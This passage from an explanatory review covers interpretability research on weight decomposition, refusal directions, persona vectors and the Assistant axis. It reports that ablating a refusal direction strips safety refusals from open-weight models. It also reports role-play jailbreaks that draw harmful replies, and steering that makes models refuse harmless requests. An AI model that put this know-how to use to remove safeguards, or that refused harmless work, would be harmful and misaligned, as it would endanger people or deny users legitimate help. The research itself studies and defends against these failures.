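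They also compared the method with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP layers using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. When they replaced all four MLP layers, the subcomponents raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting those units. But standard transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's output, while the subcomponents are trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is closer to what this comparison measures. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, the subcomponents no longer had a clear lead, though they held up better when training and testing used different objectives.

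The subcomponents have a clearer advantage over transcoders when the researcher allows more units. Transcoders tend to use extra capacity to split general units into narrower ones, so the number in use grows roughly in proportion to the number available. But the number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 over an eightfold range of capacity, which suggests that the count reflects something about the model and not just the researcher's settings.

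### Previous-token attention across several heads

Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, head 1.1 puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Researchers who study one head at a time would have to find this behaviour separately in each. Bushnaq and colleagues traced it to one query subcomponent (316) and one key subcomponent (329).

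For each head, every pair of a query piece and a key piece adds its own term to the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j:

(xᵢ·v_q) × (u_q·R u_k) × (v_k·xⱼ)

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the pieces. In the middle factor, u_q and u_k are the parts of the write vectors that belong to this head, and R is the rotation from the model's rotary position encoding, which depends on the distance between the tokens. Query piece 316 is causally important at 96.7% of positions and key piece 329 at 99.8%. Because both are almost always on, their effect on attention depends mainly on the middle factor, which is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1.1 and several others.

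Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on the average attention pattern. These results are better evidence of a shared function than the weights alone, because a piece can have non-zero weights in a head without affecting what the head does.

But query piece 316 also pairs with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common joining words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that differ between heads. Because each function depends on a pair of pieces, deleting the query piece to stop the model attending to the previous token would probably disrupt its attention to boundaries too.

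Heads are still useful units for part of this computation. The query and key pieces determine where several heads attend, but each head has its own OV matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the heads copy mostly different information from recent tokens. Some functions are also concentrated in fewer heads. Query piece 308, which detects verbs such as "is" and "seems" after "it" or "there", has most of its weight in head 1.3 and most of the rest in head 1.5.

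### A small circuit that reproduces the answer

Bushnaq and colleagues also studied a pronoun prediction similar to the one in GPT-2. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Two routes contribute most directly to this prediction. One carries information about the princess's gender to the next position through attention in the last layer, and the other detects the verb and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely. Removing the attention output piece at the end of the gender route changes the top prediction to "his".

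To see how many subcomponents the prediction needs, they trained new causal importances for this prompt alone. Training without random or adversarial masks produced a circuit of six subcomponents that gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when a four-step adversarial search adjusted the masks of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. Including the search in training produced a circuit of 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same search.

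The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they don't explain why the model gives it when everything else is switched on, because they don't suppress the other pathways that would lead to different words. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most research that finds small subnetworks by learning masks without adversarial tests. They didn't test the GPT-2 masks, which could well have this weakness because nobody checked what happens when some of the masked-out directions are partly switched back on.

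### Rewriting the emoticon piece

The emoticon edit tests whether a subcomponent can be used to change the model's behavior. The aim is to make the model predict "o" after the eyes of an emoticon, such as ":", ";" or "=", without changing its other predictions. These characters also appear in ordinary sentences, code and equations, so making "o" more likely after every colon would worsen predictions in a lot of other text. The edit therefore has to use what the model has computed from the context.

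Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the MLP output matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon and respond little or not at all to the same characters elsewhere. They chose one of them, number 2359, and left its read direction v unchanged. They replaced its write vector u with a vector of length α that points away from the unembedding direction of "o". The new weight matrix is

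W′ = W − (u + α û)vᵀ

where û is the unembedding direction of "o", scaled to length 1. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's projection on v is negative when it detects an emoticon. If the projection is −4 and α is 3, the edited piece writes (−3) × (−4) = 12 units *towards* "o". On text where the projection is zero, it writes nothing.

The edited model predicted "o" after the eyes of emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues varied α and compared the probability of "o" with two kinds of side effect, both measured as the KL divergence from the original model. The first was measured on the 20 tokens before and after each position where the subcomponent is causally important, and the second on tokens from the whole dataset, excluding those positions.

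As a baseline, they used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to a frozen matrix. They applied it to the same MLP matrix, rewarding predictions of "o" in the right places and penalizing changes to the surrounding tokens. With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit on nearby tokens but a worse one across the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as about as low as those of fine-tuning, but says a performance gap remains.

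The hand edit works, but ordinary training with nearly a thousand examples works better. Unlike training, the hand edit needs no examples of the new behaviour, and a person can see directly what it does. Finding the piece to edit required training a decomposition of the whole model, which is far more work than fine-tuning one matrix, though a single decomposition could serve many edits.

This experiment improves on the pronoun edit in GPT-2, which wasn't tested for side effects on other text. Still, both of this experiment's measures leave out the positions where the subcomponent is causally important. If the subcomponent sometimes responds to a colon that isn't part of an emoticon, and the edited model then predicts "o", that would count as a success. How much this matters depends on how selective the subcomponent is.

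As in the pronoun edit, it is unsurprising that writing a word's unembedding direction makes the word more likely, especially when only one layer follows. Knowing when to write it is harder, and the decomposition's read direction determines that. A steering vector added at every position would instead push every prediction towards "o". A probe trained to detect emoticons could also provide a read direction, and comparing it with the one from the decomposition would show how much the learned subcomponent adds.

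Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, and they used the simplest possible write direction. They suggest that side effects could be reduced by choosing a write direction that has less effect on the last layer, or by using a hybrid method that fixes the read direction and trains the write direction.

### Larger models

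A model with 67 million parameters is about half the size of GPT-2 small, and fully decomposing a large model would take vast computing power. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose recovering only the pieces that process chosen inputs and leaving all other text to one large catch-all piece. They tested this on toy models and on language models trained on The Pile, and extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The method would suit someone who wants to change one behaviour without understanding the rest of the model, but the tests don't show whether it works on a large model.

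The most direct evidence about scale is discouraging for the adversarial method. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD ties each rank-one piece to a feature in the model's activations that switches the piece on or off. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, which is a more direct training signal than the whole model's output many layers later.

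In one test, a language model was given four passages that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20. In another test, Cao and colleagues picked a feature in the matrix's output, deleted the pieces with the largest estimated effect on it, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all others. They divided the result by the same measurement for randomly chosen pieces, so a score of 1 means the edit was no more precise than a random one.

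| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Edit precision | Adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Edit precision | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's pieces were about as hard to interpret as random groups of passages, and editing them was no better than editing at random. Ignoring low causal importances had helped a lot on Bushnaq and colleagues' model, but it didn't change this result. Adding ASPD's local training signal to the adversarial method helped only slightly.

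These results come from the developers of a competing method, who used the same penalty weights for the adversarial method on all three models. They also decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed them all together. Better tuning might therefore improve the scores. But the edits were no better than random even on GPT-2 small, so model size can't be the only reason for the poor results.

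ASPD's edits are less precise than the ratios suggest. On Qwen3-8B, the change in the target feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the other features, although this was 6.7 times better than random.

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and recovered much of the indirect object circuit without labels from earlier work. In head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, deleting one query piece and one key piece from the weights strongly reduced the head's attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were less specific than the task needs. For example, one in head 5.5 responds to any token that follows a name, not just one that follows the repeated name.

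ASPD achieves this partly by dropping two of the four requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and the unused ones don't have to be removable in every combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements back and found that doing so had mixed or harmful effects on their test results. ASPD's pieces are easier to interpret and edit, but there is less reason to believe they are parts of the original matrix. Deleting a piece subtracts a matrix that was useful in the training procedure, which may not be the same as removing something the model had.

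## Refusal: how many directions one behaviour needs

Refusal is a whole pattern of response, in which a chat model declines a request, often apologizes and usually gives a reason. One direction could more plausibly control a pronoun or an emoticon, which is a single token. Yet researchers can make many models refuse harmless requests by adding one vector to the residual stream, and they have found many different vectors that work. One direction is enough to control the refusals that safety training produces, but models' representation of refusal is more complicated than that, and other kinds of refusal are harder to control.

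### The refusal direction

The claim that refusal depends on a single direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They calculated the difference between the two groups' mean activations at every layer and at each formatting token between the instruction and the reply, such as the marker that ends the user's turn. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts without changing other behaviour much.

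To induce refusal, they added this vector at every token position in the layer it came from. They didn't rescale it, so the edit shifted activations by the average difference between harmless and harmful prompts. The models then refused harmless instructions that they normally follow. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

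The effect varied in strength between models. As a quick measure, Arditi and colleagues used the log-odds that a reply would start with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". With the vector added, the log-odds on harmless validation prompts averaged 7.68 for Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a probability of 99.95%. For Llama 3 70B the average was only 0.13, or about 53%.

Someone with access to a model's weights can also use such a direction to suppress refusals. Arditi and colleagues see this as a sign that these models' safety training is brittle.

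They describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The yoga reply is consistent with this, because the model invented a danger as well as declining.

### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means gives only one vector, so it can't show how many others would work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by training them. They adjusted a random vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. A penalty discouraged changes to ordinary replies. Adding the trained vector induced refusal more effectively than adding the difference in means.

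They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, including its edges. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Negative weights are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction would work against the others.

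Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest controlled refusal much less well in cones with more dimensions, so five isn't a sharp limit. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported larger cones, possibly because their residual streams have more room for perpendicular directions (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

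Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other. Removing one from an activation leaves the activation's projection on the other unchanged at that point, but later layers process the edited activation and can change the projection in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between a trained direction and the difference-in-means direction. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged in every layer.

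When they added this condition to the training, they still found several directions that controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. They acknowledge that training all these directions towards the same target responses may have made distinct mechanisms harder to find.

### A definition of steering dimensionality

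Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to settle how many directions control requires. (They are a different group from the one that found the indirect object circuit.) They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably control it, both by adding directions and by removing them. If S(k) is the success of steering with k dimensions, a behaviour with dimensionality t should satisfy:

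S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k below t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k at or above t

Control should therefore improve up to dimension t and then level off.

The steerability score measures success as the share of replies that are coherent and show the intended change. If 140 of 150 replies refuse as intended but 10 of those are gibberish, the score is 130/150, or 87%. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged both properties. Without the coherence requirement, a model that produced only gibberish could count as refusing, because it has also stopped answering.

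To build the subspaces, Wang and colleagues took 200 contrastive pairs and subtracted the activation for the negative example from the one for the positive example. This gives a table of 200 difference vectors, which they summarized with 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions using three methods:

- K-means sorts the differences into k clusters and uses the average of each. With one cluster, this is the ordinary difference in means.
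- Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the overall average, then finds the directions along which the differences vary most.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the strongest directions without subtracting the average.

These methods can give very different directions. Suppose there are three differences, (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), so K-means with one cluster gives the first axis, and so does SVD. PCA first subtracts the average, which removes the component all three differences share and leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), so it gives the second axis.

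### Safety refusals and instructed refusals

Wang and colleagues applied this to two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first is refusal triggered by safety training, where each pair contains a harmful query and a harmless one. The second is refusal in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Here each pair contains the same harmless query twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a helpful answer.

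They tested adding on 50 harmless queries, with three replies to each. They tested removal on four other sets of 50 prompts, which combined harmful or harmless queries with different instructions to refuse.

Safety refusal was one-dimensional in this sense. A single direction nearly reached the best score in both models, and larger subspaces added little. Several directions also worked about equally well. K-means, SVD and PCA all gave effective control on Qwen, but PCA failed on Llama, possibly because it subtracts the average, as in the example. The success of both K-means and SVD on Llama is only weak evidence that different directions work, since the two methods can pick nearly the same one. PCA's success on Qwen is better evidence.

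General refusal was different. On Llama, the score stopped improving much after three dimensions with K-means, but removing even five dimensions failed to stop the refusals. A score that levels off is therefore not enough to establish a behaviour's dimensionality, because control can still be poor at that point. On Qwen, removal changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Removing the safety subspaces had little effect on refusals that followed a general instruction.

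Wang and colleagues choose the strength of each direction on validation prompts and then keep it fixed, so adding a combination of five directions is the same as adding a single vector. A larger subspace just offers more vectors to choose from. Only the removal test can therefore show that a behaviour needs several directions at once. On Qwen, removing three or more dimensions also damaged coherence for safety refusal, so the evidence that control levels off there comes mostly from one and two dimensions.

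The two kinds of refusal also differ in where the activations come from. For safety refusal, the researchers read them at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to reply. For general refusal, they read them at the end of a finished reply, well after the model has decided to refuse. The five dimensions may have failed because they represent text that contains a refusal, not the decision to refuse. Reading activations at the end of prompts with and without an instruction to refuse would be a fairer comparison. This objection doesn't apply to the safety subspaces' failure on general refusals, so that failure is stronger evidence that the two kinds work differently.

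### How one direction can be enough when many work

The claim that one dimension suffices is about how many directions an edit has to use, so it is consistent with the claim that the researcher could choose from many directions that work.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose later layers trigger refusal whenever an activation's projection on r = (0.71, 0.71) is high enough. Adding 3 units along r raises the projection by 3, while adding 3 units along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises it by about 2.1. These two perpendicular directions can therefore both cause refusal if the edit is strong enough. In a larger space, five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with r, and every non-negative combination of them is at least that similar to r. Later layers that respond only to r could therefore produce a five-dimensional cone of vectors that induce refusal.

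The effect of removing a direction is harder to explain in this way. If an activation points along r, removing one of those five directions leaves 80% of the reading in place. Directions that have an effect when removed, and that don't affect each other, are therefore better evidence for several mechanisms than directions that work when added.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested how interchangeable refusal directions are. The researchers calculated 11 directions for different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. But adding any of the 11 made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The researchers compare this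 shared effect to a single control knob.

At those strengths, nearly everything is refused, which could hide differences between the directions. There were also exceptions on other models. The direction for incomplete questions left Qwen 7B at 50% and 47%, no higher than the 50% an unsteered model is certain to get on this test set.

The directions did change *how* the model refused. The direction for humanizing questions made it reply that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, plus many that belong to only one or a few kinds. They suggest that the shared features determine whether the model refuses and the others influence the style. But roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety refusals remained after the main safety direction was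 removed, so those must depend partly on something else. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding about general refusal.

A cosine similarity of around 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared core than it looks, because Joad and colleagues calculated nearly all their directions by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two kinds of refusal form an equilateral triangle, the two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even though the two kinds of refusal are no closer to each other than to harmless prompts.

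Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own harmless prompts. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number, and another because answering would be unsafe or invade someone's privacy. The other two are answerable versions of these. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

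The difference between the two directions mostly affects the reason given for refusing. Son and colleagues found that the shared direction promotes words like "sorry" and "regret", while the difference separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". This difference becomes pronounced only in the last few layers. They propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more harmless prompts, though the effect was much larger in Llama than in Gemma. In one of their examples, adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the stated reason to match.

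Directions can also induce refusal through different effects earlier in the process. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction, where activations mostly reflect whether a request is harmful, and a refusal direction from the last token before the reply, where they mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. On Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

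To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified them as harmful. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, but the test does not rule out that the refusal direction also changes the model's judgement of harm. "No" was already the correct answer, and a direction that favours negative replies could preserve it even if the judgement had changed.

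### How refusal steering acts inside the model

If different vectors act on the same later computation, they should use the same parts of the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) by tracing a refusal vector's effect through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B.

They compared the model with and without the vector at each token of the steered reply, skipping tokens where both versions would choose the same word. At the remaining tokens, they measured the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered one. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributes to this difference, using gradients at ten steering strengths, from a tenth of the full strength upwards, instead of patching every connection.

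They built a circuit from the most important connections and tested it by steering the model while holding all other connections at their unsteered values. If the logit difference is −4 without steering and +6 with it, a circuit that reaches +4.5 has recovered 8.5 of the 10 points, or 85%. Recovering 85% took about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen, counting only those from the steered layer onwards.

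Cheng and colleagues repeated this on Gemma and Llama with two learned vectors. They trained one to make refusal text more likely, and the other to make the model prefer refusals to compliant replies. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but their circuits overlapped by around 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. This is direct evidence that quite different directions can cause refusal through mostly the same circuit, at least when they are added at the same layer. Components still help to explain steering, since these circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP layers.

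Very few of the most important connections led into the queries or keys, which determine where a head attends. To check this, Cheng and colleagues steered the models while blocking one kind of effect at a time. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each model still refused. The last column shows the loss of steering performance averaged across all three models, including tests of the opposite edit.

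| Effect of steering that is blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 98 | – |
| All changes to attention weights | 97 | 86 | 93 | 8.83% |
| All changes to what heads read through their OV matrices | 43 | 1 | 51 | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on the OV matrices | 65 | 11 | 81 | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 71 | 47 | 38 | 45.17% |

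Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing the information attention heads move, rather than where they attend. The inhibition channel in GPT-2 instead redirects a later head's attention.

This is partly because a head's attention weights sum to one, so adding the same steering vector at every position shifts the weighted average of the activations by exactly that vector. The head's output then shifts by the steering vector multiplied by the OV matrix, wherever the head attends, although a normalization step changes the size of the shift. The effect of a vector added at only one position would depend much more on the attention weights.

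Cheng and colleagues call this shift the head's steering value vector. Its direction is fixed for each head, so they could read it as word preferences in the same way as a logit receptor. In Gemma, the steering value vector of head 16.1 promotes words like "forbidding" and "prohibition" for all three steering vectors. This method can reveal meaning that isn't visible in the steering vector itself. The top words for one learned vector included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", but passing it through individual heads gave words like "never" and "safety". The researchers selected these examples from each head's top 20 words, so a typical word on those lists is less clear.

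Some heads counteract the edit. Head 17.6 in Gemma had a strong negative effect, and its steering value vector yielded words related to harm only when reversed. The steering vector makes this head remove a concept that other heads add, which could be a side effect of superposition.

The study doesn't explain what the MLP layers do with the vector, although blocking its direct effect on them weakens steering about as much as blocking its direct effect on the OV matrices. It also covers only one steering layer in each model, so vectors added at other layers might work through different circuits.

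### Removing most of the numbers in a steering vector

Cheng and colleagues also used their gradients to estimate which coordinates of a steering vector matter, and set the others to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of the coordinates removed on Gemma, 88% on Qwen and 96% on Llama, which leaves roughly 120 of 3,072 coordinates on Llama. Much of this needs no special method, since on Gemma removing the smallest coordinates worked up to about 80%, and removing random ones worked up to about 40%. The remaining coordinates also overlapped between the three kinds of vector more than expected by chance.

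A vector with 120 non-zero entries is still one direction, so the number of non-zero entries is separate from the number of directions refusal needs. The number of non-zero entries also depends on the residual stream's coordinates, which have no special status. Rotating them would generally turn a sparse vector into one with no zeros.

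## Character traits: persona vectors, the Assistant axis and emergent misalignment

Refusal appears only when a request calls for it, but a character trait such as sycophancy can affect every reply. Researchers have found directions for many traits, and one that measures how far a chat model has moved away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Steering along these directions can make harmful replies much rarer with little loss of general ability, but steering along a direction named for one trait often changes others too.

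### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated its construction, so that a researcher only has to supply a description of the trait. They used the method for traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making up facts). Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, followed the same steps for a wider range of concepts:

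1. Given the description, a language model writes pairs of opposite system prompts (instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts) and a set of questions.
2. The model under study answers each question under both prompts of each pair.
3. For each pair of answers, the researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and subtracts one average from the other.
4. The mean of all these differences is the persona vector for that layer.

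*Steering at the Source* (2026) narrows persona steering to particular attention heads. It uses five pairs of prompts and 100 questions, which give 500 differences per layer. For the trait of evil, one pair contrasts an instruction to show malice with one to be ethical and helpful.

The projection of an activation onto the vector measures how strongly the trait is present. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can use this measurement to monitor a model, and can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

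In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models scored between 4% and 34% for these traits before steering and below 6% with it. Coherence stayed above 89% except with the hallucination vector in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40% at the highest steering strength.

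Some traits are much harder to steer than others. Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful vector often exists but takes a long search to find, because the best layer and strength differ from trait to trait. They found that steering works best in layers where the differences from step 3, measured at the last token of the prompt, point in similar directions. Searching only the 15 layers where these directions are most similar took 39.8% fewer trials on average to get close to the best result.

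Other traits remain hard to steer because their direction changes with the question. For example, if sycophancy appears as flattery in replies about poems and as false agreement in replies about physics, the average of the two directions may not suit either. The best result tended to be worse for traits whose direction varied more (a correlation of −0.46).

### Adding a trait during training to prevent it

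Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which *adds* the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector removes the training pressure on the model to learn the trait. Suppose imitating sycophantic training examples requires a projection of 5 on the sycophancy vector, and the model's projection is normally 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the extra 4. If the vector supplies it instead, the weights can stay as they are, and the projection returns to 1 when the researcher removes the vector.

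In a follow-up, Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Tang and colleagues tested how it affects safety by fine-tuning each model on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without the vector, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait after training. The last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

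| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score, strength 3 | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
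| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Preventative steering preserved general ability. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, and coherence stayed steady. But the models still learned most of the trait in nearly every case, and the hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in harmful compliance came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96% for the trait.

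This may be partly because training on the hallucination data had weakened refusal. Without a vector, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucination and 8% after training on sycophancy, so the vector may mostly have prevented this damage. Hallucination and refusal are plausibly linked, because Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety have similar directions. A model that learns to invent an answer when it doesn't know one may also learn to refuse less in general.

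Other side effects might not be as welcome. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench result didn't change, but its compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU would not have revealed any of these side effects. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small changes such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could be noise.

### Finding the Assistant axis

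To build a persona vector, researchers first choose a trait to control. *The Assistant Axis*, a paper from Anthropic, the University of Oxford and the MATS research programme, instead compares a model's default character with hundreds of others it can play. The researchers used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt. A judge model discarded answers that did not take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

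Principal component analysis showed that the roles vary along relatively few directions. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component was almost the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the evaluVators' end but had middling values on the other components.

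The researchers then defined the Assistant axis as the average default activation minus the average of the role vectors. In the middle layer of each model, this difference in means has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. They recommend using the difference in means instead because the first component might represent something else in another model.

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity. When Qwen was instructed to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

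The axis seems to draw on characters that models learn before assistant training. When the researchers added it to base models, which have had no chat training, completions of sentences such as "My job is to" shifted towards therapists and consultants and away from religious callings.

### Drift during conversations

To see how models move along the axis during conversations, the researchers had other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user.

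The drift depends more on what the user has just written than on how far the model has already moved. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model in character as the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. So a model that has drifted can also return. After a jailbreak made Qwen adopt the persona of a dealer in insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back far enough that it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

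Harmful answers are more likely, but not certain, when a model is further from the Assistant end of the axis. The researchers had Qwen answer one question in a role and then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. But the axis only measures departure from the default character, so an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

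### Capping compared with constant addition

The researchers tested two ways of keeping models near the Assistant end, using jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone who would go along with a harmful request. On 1,100 of these prompts, the three models gave harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the harmful question. One method, adding a constant vector towards the Assistant end, substantially reduced the rate of harmful replies. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. For example, Llama suggested a boycott instead of vandalism.

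A constant vector also steers the model when it is already behaving as the Assistant. Capping mostly avoids this because it changes only activations below a floor. The researchers set the floor near the average projection of the model's default replies, so capping probably adjusts some ordinary replies slightly too. Capping helped only when they applied it to several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

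With these settings, the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and performance didn't drop on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, grade-school maths and emotional intelligence. A 60% reduction would still leave the models giving harmful replies to roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so the gain could be smaller on new prompts. They also didn't test any frontier models or models in reasoning mode.

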